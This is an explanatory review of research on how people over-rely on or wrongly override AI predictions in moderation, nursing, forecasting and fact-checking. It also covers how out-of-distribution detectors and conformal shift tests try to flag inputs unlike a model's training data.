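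Lai and colleagues compared a model trained on comments from the same community with an OOD model trained on different data. They measured precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. With both models, the participants' rules gave higher precision than the model alone. People could therefore find some areas where even the OOD model was more reliable.

Combining rules with the familiar model also outperformed the traditional method of reporting every comment that contains a chosen keyword. Participants improved the OOD model too, but keyword rules without any model would have been better still. Participants had to decide where to trust the model, and the task did not lead them to question whether to use it at all.

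Unlike a nurse on a busy ward, people using this approach have time to examine many cases before they have to act. But the rules can become outdated. If a community starts using a word in a new way, a rule that once identified reliable predictions may now identify unreliable ones, and the moderators have to discover this while the system is running.

Lai and colleagues also describe a small real-world trial in which they used a version of their model to report toxic comments in a Reddit community. The moderators asked them to switch it off because it raised too many false alarms. These moderators did notice that the model was unsuitable, but its errors were easy to see because each false alarm put a harmless comment in front of them. Missed toxic comments would have been much harder to notice.

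### Misleading predictions about hospital patients

Participants in most of these experiments were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods studied people with clinical training, as they describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to each review ten past intensive-care cases and rate their concern about each patient. A good result meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

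Participants reviewed cases with no AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need urgent care, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes. They could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results in all four conditions.

Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Suppose that, without AI, people gave an emergency patient a concern rating of 7 and another patient a 4, a difference of three points. If they performed 100% worse, the difference would disappear. At 120% worse, they would rate the emergency patient 0.6 points below the other one.

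The AI struggled with some cases that people handled easily without it. They knew enough to reject its prediction, but seeing the prediction changed their assessment. In further analysis, Morey and colleagues found that participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was right or wrong, and concluded that the problem was neither a lack of effort nor a deliberate decision to leave the judgement to the AI.

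Adding notes to the prediction made no significant difference, and notes alone had a similar but weaker effect. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), performance collapsed even when the accompanying data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it overwhelmed the effect of the notes.

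The order in which people work may help explain this. Lu and Yin's participants gave their own answer before they saw the model's, so they knew when they disagreed with it. A nurse who sees a prediction while forming a first impression may never form a separate opinion to compare with it. The hospital experiment does not test this explanation, but it would explain how people could fail to make judgements with AI that they made easily without it.

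Morey and colleagues sorted their results by how correct the predictions were, not by how closely each patient resembled the training data, and a model can make misleading predictions even for patients who do resemble it. Their experiment therefore measures the damage a wrong prediction can do, but not whether people become more careful when a patient is unlike those in the training data. It also included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show how experienced staff in general would respond.

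The size of the damage from misleading predictions still matters for distribution shifts, because a shift can make such predictions more common. As a rough illustration, suppose every prediction either improves performance by 60% or reduces it by 108%, the midpoints of the two ranges. If one prediction in ten is misleading, the average gain is about 43%. If a shift raises this to three in ten, the average gain is still about 10%. A hospital that measured only average performance would conclude that the AI was helping its nurses, even though it was making their judgement much worse for three times as many patients as before.

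## Experiments on distrust of algorithms and mistaken overrides

An operator who learns to be wary of misleading predictions may start rejecting good ones. Psychologists study this mistake mainly with forecasting tasks, in which people can use a statistical model's predictions or their own.

### Choosing between a model and oneself

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with about 2,400 people. In three of them, participants read application details of past business students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. In the other two, participants ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

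In four of the experiments, one group made 10 or 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

Choosing the model would have earned participants more in every group. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model's results and human results, 83% saw the model do better. Even this 83% chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one experiment the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

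In the first experiment, participants also estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth. The bonus was one dollar for each such forecast, so the average bonuses give the actual rates.

| | Actual rate | Estimate after seeing no results | After seeing own results | After seeing the model's results | After seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 18% | 47% | 48% | 28% | 37% |
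| Participant | 14% | 37% | 27% | 33% | 32% |

People greatly overestimated the model at first, and seeing its results brought their estimates closer to the truth, so some loss of confidence was justified. But people who had seen both sets of results still thought their own predictions came within five percentiles more than twice as often as they did. They also rated the model as slightly more accurate than themselves. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

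People's attachment to their own forecasts can't fully explain this, because in the last experiment they chose between the model and a stranger, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it.

Participants may have had a more reasonable motive. They rated the model as better at weighing information consistently, but thought people were better at learning from mistakes and, in the student task, at detecting exceptions. People may do better on unusual cases, but these experiments contained no distribution shift. Participants also had to accept or reject the model for all the forecasts that counted, so they could not override it only on the exceptions.

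Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed another explanation in 2020. They argued that people reject algorithms in uncertain domains because each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before. Suppose dissatisfaction is the square root of the error. A model that is always 16 units off then produces a dissatisfaction of 4. A person who is 1 unit off half the time and 36 units off otherwise produces an average of only 3.5, despite a larger average error of 18.5. People with this preference would gamble on a forecaster who is sometimes almost exactly right. If a shift made outcomes harder to predict, they might abandon a model that was still the best available. However, participants in the 2015 experiments thought the model was more likely than a person to make a perfect prediction, so the hope of a perfect answer doesn't explain their choices.

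### A small power to adjust

People are much more willing to use a model if they can change its answers a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict school students' percentiles on a mathematics test and told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

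The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. Those allowed 10 percentiles changed the forecasts by an average of only 5.

This works well when the model is better than the person, but a tight limit also prevents an operator from correcting a large error. In the earlier example, predicted hospital stays were 10 hours too short for children. A nurse who could change them by only 2 hours would have to leave an error of at least 8 hours, even if she knew what was wrong.

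Letting people choose their exceptions freely can reduce the benefit of using a model. In the airline task, some participants could replace any 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with their own, much as an operator does when overriding a system. Of this group, 77% used the model, compared with 47% of participants who could not change its forecasts, but the group's forecasts were no more accurate on average. Some of those who used the model made large changes that cancelled much of its advantage.

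In the last experiment, people who had been able to modify the model's forecasts were also more tolerant of its mistakes and more willing to keep using it. But if such mistakes were the first signs of a distribution shift, greater tolerance would delay the operator's response.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, challenged the idea that people generally prefer human judgement. They measured the weight people gave to advice:

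weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 50, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. In direct comparisons, people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people.

This is compatible with the 2015 results, because participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in themselves. People may appreciate an algorithm until they see its mistakes. But Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer an expert system's arguments on logic problems after seeing it err. Trust also depends on the subject. In another study they cite, people imagining themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer.

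The size of the errors can also affect whether people show algorithm aversion. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, people learned about either an AI's past error or a human forecaster's. Aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller or the human's became larger.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect and give each error too much weight. In one simulated warehouse task, the automation was always 75% reliable. People told this figure underestimated its reliability, while people told it was 90% reliable judged it more accurately. An accurate description can leave people with too little trust, but an inflated one would be dangerous once conditions shift away from the training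 data.

People also find it hard to keep track of reliability that varies from case to case. Zhang and colleagues asked students to classify shapes with automated suggestions. In one experiment, each session used an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. In another, aids of different reliability alternated at random, and reliability had less effect on performance. The researchers excluded four of the 36 participants from the first experiment because they got most of the difficult shapes wrong when the reliable aid misled them. The researchers took this as a sign of disengagement, but the exclusions also removed some of the strongest examples of over-reliance.

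Recent research doesn't yet show which pattern to expect in a given workplace. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found only 22 studies since 2018 that met its criteria, which included objective measures of whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. The studies used inconsistent measures, and 20 tested novices. Twenty used procedures with several steps, such as asking for an answer before and after the advice, so the results may not apply to operators who see the recommendation immediately.

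### Averaging at a fixed weight

The same person can override a model too much on some cases and too little on others. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied a habit they call naïve advice weighting, in which people average their own prediction with the algorithm's and always use the same weights:

final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction

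The weight w should depend on whether the person knows something useful that the algorithm doesn't. Suppose a model predicts how many patients will come to an emergency department tomorrow, and the manager gives equal weight to the model's prediction and their own guess. On an ordinary day, the manager knows nothing that the model doesn't, but on another day, the manager has heard that a neighbouring hospital will be closed.

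| | Ordinary day | Neighbouring hospital closed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own prediction | 120 | 160 |
| Average of the two | 110 | 130 |
| Patients who arrive | 100 | 160 |

The same rule led the manager to raise the prediction by 10 on the ordinary day, when it needed no change, and by only 30 on the day of the closure, when it needed an increase of 60.

If the other hospital closes on one day in ten, the manager's average error is 12 patients, twice what it would be if they always accepted the model's prediction. A different fixed weight would not solve the problem. In this example, if closures occur on fewer than a quarter of days, the best fixed weight on the manager's guess is zero. But a department that used that weight would underestimate by 60 patients whenever the other hospital closed.

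This mistake is different from the one in *Warnings and Endorsements*, where people corrected familiar and unfamiliar cases by similar amounts. The manager's correction is three times as large on the day of the closure, but the weight is the same.

Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to use fixed weights, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which information the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though they could not see how it used that information. Given the same kind of list, the manager in the example would learn that the model does not account for closures at other hospitals, and so would have a reason to override it on that day.

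In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only to account for information it lacked. This reduced error by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports the similar approach of asking people how much to adjust for their private information instead of asking for a complete forecast. The manager would answer "none" on the ordinary day and "60 more" on the other. This helps because people use the information the algorithm already has inconsistently, and the narrower question keeps that inconsistency out of the forecast.

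These methods suit shifts the operator has heard about, such as an epidemic or a closure. They help less when the data change in a way nobody has noticed, because the operator then has no private information to add.

### Less effort and too little weight on the AI

Complacency and excessive overriding can also occur together on a single case. Agarwal and colleagues found both in their fact-checking experiment (latest version August 2026). In the first stage, run in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match actual frequencies, so that, for example, about 80% of statements rated 80% likely to be true were true. Participants could search the web, and they learned the right answer after each statement.

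Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). They did better than the AI when it was unsure, and were right 62% of the time when it gave a statement a 50% chance of being true. But when the AI was more confident, giving a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. They checked less and still departed from the AI too often, and an example shows how this can happen.

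Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1. After a brief search, someone finds evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the statement is false. The odds fall to 4 to 3, a 57% chance of being true, so the person should still answer "true". But if they put too much faith in their brief search and treat the evidence as nine times as likely to appear if the statement is false, the odds fall to 4 to 9, or 31%, and they mistakenly override the AI by answering "false".

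According to Agarwal and colleagues, this overconfidence explains almost all of the participants' under-response to the AI. Participants gave the AI's predictions about the right weight but were too sure of their own information. Of the statements they marked as definitely false, 29% were true. Their reduced effort made their own information only slightly less accurate.

An earlier study of radiologists points to a different cause. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's information relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist and an AI each put the chance of disease at 80% because of the same shadow on a scan, their agreement adds nothing and the chance is still 80%. Someone who started from even odds and treated the two opinions as independent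 would conclude that it was 94%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that the effect of AI advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. A person can therefore undervalue an AI that disagrees with them and become too certain when it agrees.

The best policy in the fact-checking experiment was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and let people decide the rest with access to its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that this would raise accuracy to 75.1%, and the results of a further experiment closely matched their predictions. They also estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, involving people would be only negligibly better than full automation.

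However, this policy depends on the AI's probabilities being correct. After a distribution shift, a model may be wrong on many cases where it is confident, and under this policy no person would see them. Agarwal and colleagues note that designers can readjust the probabilities if the data change slowly. A sudden change would leave designers little time to do so.

### Can visible errors explain both mistakes?

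People seem to trust automation too much in some experiments and too little in others. One explanation is that they respond to visible errors rather than to whether the model can handle the case. They would then trust it too much before the first such error and too little afterwards.

Suppose one case in 20 is unfamiliar to a model. The model is wrong on 5% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, while an operator working alone is wrong on 15% of each.

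| What the operator does | Errors on familiar cases | Errors on unfamiliar cases | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 5% | 50% | 7.3% |
| Never follows the model | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Follows it only on familiar cases | 5% | 15% | 5.5% |

An operator who trusts the model until the first visible error and then abandons it moves from the top row to the middle row, which doubles the error rate. That error is also a poor guide to the model's limits. About two-thirds of the model's errors are on familiar cases, because these are so common. If the operator notices 60% of errors on familiar cases but only 20% on unfamiliar ones, 85% of the errors they notice are on familiar cases.

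The 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues support this explanation, since people expected far too much of the model before they saw its results and tended to avoid it afterwards. In research cited by Zhang and colleagues, automation failures damaged trust more on easy tasks than on difficult ones, apparently because people notice failures on easy tasks more readily. Lu and Yin also found that disagreeing with a model could make people rely on it less when they felt sure of their own answers.

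Other results don't fit as well. In Dijkstra's study, people still preferred the expert system after seeing it make mistakes. The experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* suggest that people consider how large the errors are and how well a human would do, so seeing an error doesn't always put them off. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a visible failure seemed to make people more careful only until the next success, though this result came from very few cases. The fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information can also cause needless overrides, without any loss of trust in the AI.

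The 1993 flight simulation could support either side. People whose automatic routine was unreliable throughout became complacent despite its frequent failures, but they may not have noticed enough of those failures to lose trust in it.

None of these experiments followed the same people from their first use of a model, through its first visible error, to cases outside its training data. The explanation therefore combines results from different people doing different tasks.

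Differences between the tasks may explain some of the contradiction. In the flight simulation, checking the automated task took attention away from two others. In the forecasting experiments, participants had to enter their own forecasts even if they chose the model, so rejecting it took no extra effort. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that people often rely on automation they know to be flawed in order to save effort for other work. In another study they cite, people who adjusted their trust as an aid's reliability changed were not detectably better at spotting its failures. A nurse with six other patients might therefore distrust a sepsis score and still act on it because she has no time to examine the patient.

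## Tests of whether models can flag unfamiliar inputs themselves

Software could check whether a patient is unlike the training data when a nurse has no time to examine the patient and work this out. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. Most of the detectors described here are "post-hoc", meaning that developers can add them to an already trained model. They tend to catch obvious differences and miss subtle ones, and a detector that works well on one kind of image can fail on another.

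### Why confidence is a poor guide

The simplest approach is to flag an input when the model is unsure of its answer. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each possible answer (f₁, f₂ and so on) and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …)

With two possible answers, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 2 gives the leading answer a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

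Suppose a model choosing between two answers is linear, so each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the two logits differ by 2, multiplying every input by five raises the difference to 10 and the confidence to over 99.99%. The model's confidence depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between the two answers, and an input far from that boundary may also be far from anything in the training data.

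Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so the network behaves like a different linear model in each region of possible inputs. According to *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), if someone keeps scaling up an input, the network eventually acts as a single linear function. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that such networks are almost always highly confident about inputs far enough from the training data.

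*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) adds that confidence cannot grow indefinitely because real inputs have limits, such as a pixel's maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues also developed a training method that lowered confidence on images far from the training data without making the classifier noticeably worse at its original task.

### Five ways to score unfamiliarity

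The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the pₖ. A detector that uses it flags inputs whose most probable answer still has a low probability.

The energy score uses the logits directly:

E = −ln(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …)

Inputs with higher energy are treated as less familiar. Logits of 10 and 8 give the same 88% confidence as logits of 3 and 1, but their energies are −10.1 and −3.1. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares a familiar image with an unfamiliar one. The classifier's confidence was 1.00 on the familiar image and 0.99 on the unfamiliar one, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. But energy doesn't solve the scaling problem. If scaling an input changes its logits from 1 and −1 to 5 and −5, the energy falls from −1.1 to −5.0, so the distant input looks more familiar than the original.

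Other detectors measure distance from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance d between an input's features z and a category c is given by

d² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average of the features in that category and Σ records how the features vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest category. In a neural network, the features are usually the numbers in the last layer before the logits.

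To see what Σ adds, suppose the only features are temperature and heart rate, which have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data. A patient who is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. A patient whose temperature is two standard deviations above average and whose heart rate is two below has a distance of 6.3, although each value is only as far from average as the first patient's.

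Developers can also train several models on the same data, from different random starting points, and measure how much this ensemble disagrees:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Entropy measures uncertainty. For two possible answers, it ranges from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (50:50). If two models both estimate a 50% risk of sepsis, each is maximally uncertain, but their disagreement is zero. If one estimates 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but their disagreement is 0.53 bits.

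Finally, a density model estimates P(x), how common each kind of input is. It can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs, even though this approach seems the most direct because such inputs should be rare in the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The model rated photographs of house numbers as more likely, on average, than the images it was trained on. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image, the house numbers averaged 2.39, the training images 3.39 and new images of the same kind as the training images 3.46.

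The model assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than the new CIFAR-10 images, by about 3,300 bits per image of 3,072 numbers. The same error occurred with two other kinds of density model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 pictures.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to how much each set of images varies. For example, a bell curve fitted to training values that spread widely around zero is highest at zero. Foreign values that all lie very close to zero will therefore get a higher density than most of the training data.

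### What the test figures mean

Researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. A detector that guesses at random scores 50%.

The meaning of the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR@95) depends on which images count as the target. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats unfamiliar images as the target, so its FPR@95 is the share of familiar images that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) treats familiar images as the target, so its FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. This is a miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the miss rates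 below all use this convention.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many unfamiliar inputs. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, with means two standard deviations apart (the d′ of 2 used earlier), the AUROC is 92%, but a detector set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar inputs misses 36% of unfamiliar ones.

### Obvious and subtle differences

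Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows results for their most accurate classifier, EVA02-L, on sets of images from outside those categories. Each figure comes from the detector that did best on that set.

| Unfamiliar images | Number | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 10,000 | 1.2% | 99.8% |
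| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 17,632 | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Individually checked objects (NINCO) | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| Surfaces and patterns (Textures) | 5,640 | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| The harder SSB set | 49,000 | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Mislabelled ImageNet photographs (Fi-ImageNet-1k) | 655 | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The last set consists of photographs from ImageNet's test data that show something outside the 1,000 categories. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that was mislabelled as an electric ray. More than half show a close relative of the labelled category, such as a different breed. These images had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet, so they are harder than a random sample of unfamiliar images, and they are the ones an operator would be most likely to miss.

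Replacing a small network with one about 260 times larger only reduced the best miss rate on these images from 80% to 64%. These figures are optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best detector after seeing the results, whereas a hospital has to choose its detector before it knows how its patients will change.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what should count as unfamiliar. To build the test set, annotators reviewed 2,597 doubtful photographs using an AI description and a reverse image search. They judged that 655 lay outside the categories and 962 belonged to one of them, but could not settle the remaining 980. Older test sets contain clearer mistakes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found that more than half of the images in some of these sets contained an object from a familiar category. Researchers using those sets counted a detector as wrong when it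 correctly accepted such an image.

Blurred photographs of familiar objects raise a similar problem. In the "full-spectrum" version of OpenOOD, a blurred photograph of a dog counts as familiar because the right answer is still "dog". All the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested performed much worse on this version. It is closer to what an operator needs, because a detector that flags every change in image quality will reject many correct answers, as in the simulations by Guérin and colleagues described at the start.

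#### Naming what might turn up

Some models match images with text, so a detector can compare an image with the names of things outside the familiar categories:

familiarity = similarity to familiar names / (similarity to familiar names + similarity to other names)

The choice of other names greatly affected the miss rate. Without any, the best miss rate for SigLIP2, one of the strongest models of this type, was 72% on the mislabelled photographs. Rozumnyi and colleagues then asked a language model to name 20 close relatives of each category, which reduced the miss rate to 51%. When they supplied the correct names of the objects in the test, it fell to 6%.

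The model could therefore distinguish most of these objects once someone had named them. A hospital could similarly list diseases that resemble sepsis, but not a virus that nobody had identified yet.

### Different rankings in medicine and industry

Researchers have developed many detectors on everyday photographs, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 22 existing detectors and a new one, PRISM, on everyday, medical and industrial images. The table gives AUROC for five of these detectors.

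| Detector | ImageNet photographs | Endoscopy video | Brain MRI | Wheat inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 78% | 40% | 69% | 40% |
| Energy | 42% | 33% | 66% | 26% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 90% | 74% | 99% | 99% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers, tuned on OOD examples | 54% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| PRISM | 90% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

An AUROC of 26% is worse than guessing, because unfamiliar images were usually scored as more familiar than the training images. Reversing the score would have raised the AUROC to 74%, but a developer with no unfamiliar images to test on would not know to do that. Some logit-based scores also did worse on the most extreme shifts, so larger differences were not always easier to detect.

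The tuned detector, meant for cases where developers know which shifts to expect, did best on endoscopy video but was close to guessing on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues found that the best network layers to use depended on the images they tuned it on.

PRISM avoids this tuning by combining features from several layers. It learns the main patterns of variation in the training data, then multiplies an input's Mahalanobis distance within those patterns by the amount of the input that falls outside them. It had the highest average AUROC, 93.9%, with the same settings throughout. This is promising, but PRISM's designers ran the comparison and chose the settings, so other researchers need to test it on new data.

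### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better tuning cannot fix these failures, because a classifier is trained only to tell its own categories apart and may not learn what separates them from everything else. In one demonstration, they trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 54%.

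A classifier's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an input is familiar, because it reflects how strongly the classifier favours one label. Many ImageNet photographs show several labelled objects, so the classifier gives them low confidence even though they are familiar. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Unfamiliar striped patterns also produced as much confidence as ordinary ImageNet images.

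To find out how well any feature-based detector could perform, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on both familiar and unfamiliar features, which developers can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on a set of subtle differences. Real detectors did worse, largely because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Using only the most relevant features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over ten points on average, but the best features for one set of unfamiliar images were poor for others.

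The usual remedies have their own drawbacks:

- Developers can train a model to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images. In a test by Li and colleagues, this made the model over 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar images, which it should have been able to handle.
- They can add a category for "anything else". A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but could not reliably do so for hamsters.
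- They can use disagreement between models. But as the training data grow, the plausible models converge, so they may also agree about unfamiliar inputs.

Density models fail because they estimate only P(x | familiar), while by Bayes' theorem the odds that an input is unfamiliar depend on the ratio P(x | unfamiliar) / P(x | familiar). In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar and unfamiliar values follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives an AUROC of 86%, because it scores −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, gives 92%, the best possible score.

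This argument explains why results vary so much, but it doesn't show that detectors are useless. The 1.2% miss rate on plants shows that some shifts are easy to detect. The argument also assumes that the aim is to identify inputs from a different distribution, whereas an operator usually cares more about whether the model is wrong. A familiar photograph that leaves the classifier unsure may deserve a second look, so a score that flags it could be useful even if it is wrong by the standard of Li and colleagues.

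#### When detection is learnable

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, by Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), extends a 2022 paper that asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection "learnable" if some algorithm, given enough training data, can get as close as desired to the best available rule, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are within a specified range of possibilities.

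If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap and the range of possibilities is unrestricted, no algorithm can reliably learn which inputs to flag. Suppose 10% of familiar patients have a particular chart, and half of all future patients will be unfamiliar. If every unfamiliar patient has that chart, the detector should flag it, which causes false alarms for 5% of all patients but avoids missing the 50% who are unfamiliar. If no unfamiliar patient has it, the detector should accept it. The training data include only familiar patients, so they are identical in both cases. No algorithm can therefore choose correctly in both, even with more familiar charts.

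Fang and colleagues prove that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable for detectors based on ordinary fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distributions, which makes several, but not all, of the impossible cases learnable.

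Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection can be learned, including for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data. They conclude that developers should design different algorithms for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere. This conclusion agrees with the benchmarks, though the theorems can't predict how often a given detector will miss a given shift.

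### Detecting that a stream has changed

A detector that flags individual patients can miss a change in the mix of patients, such as the change after a hospital cancels planned operations. It should flag one child among hundreds of adults, but one such case doesn't mean the patient population has changed.

Conformal tests turn any unfamiliarity score into a rank. Suppose a hospital has the scores of 99 earlier patients, and four of them are at least as high as the new patient's. The new patient's p-value is (4 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.05. If the new patient comes from the same population as the earlier ones, every rank is equally likely. A hospital that flags everyone with a p-value of 0.05 or less would therefore falsely flag 5% of familiar patients for as long as it uses the test.

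To test the whole stream, a conformal test martingale places an imaginary bet on each p-value. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after every patient by a factor that averages 1 if nothing has changed. One such factor is

ε × p^(ε − 1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.8, a p-value of 0.001 multiplies the stake by 3.2, and a p-value of 1 multiplies it by 0.8. One very unusual patient therefore has only a limited effect, but a run of slightly unusual ones can make the stake grow very large.

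*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) gives the standard guarantee that if the detector raises an alarm when the stake exceeds 1/α, the chance of a false alarm is at most α. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), a threshold of 100 keeps this chance at or below 1% at any time during monitoring. This guarantee is stricter than the one for the CUSUM tally described earlier, which allows false alarms at a known average rate.

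The guarantee covers false alarms but not detection speed. If a shift raises the share of p-values below 0.05 from 5% to 9%, with the other p-values changing to match, then with ε at 0.8 the stake grows by about 2.7% per patient and reaches 100 after roughly 170 patients. With ε at 0.5, it tends to shrink, so the test may never raise an alarm. According to *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026), a betting rule fixed in advance affects the test's power but not its false-alarm guarantee.

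Detection takes even longer when a shift follows a long period of ordinary inputs, because the stake tends to shrink while nothing is wrong. After 1,000 ordinary patients, the test in this example would need about 1,000 more to detect the same shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) notes that shifts rarely happen at the start of deployment, so this delay matters in practice. One remedy is to combine bets that start at different times, an option included in the software that *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* describes.

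#### When the comparison group changes too

The standard test compares each patient with everyone seen so far, including patients who arrived after the shift. As these post-shift patients accumulate, later ones look more typical and the evidence of a shift weakens. If the hospital in the pandemic example had used such a test, a feverish patient with the virus would have stood out in the first week but might have looked normal by the second month.

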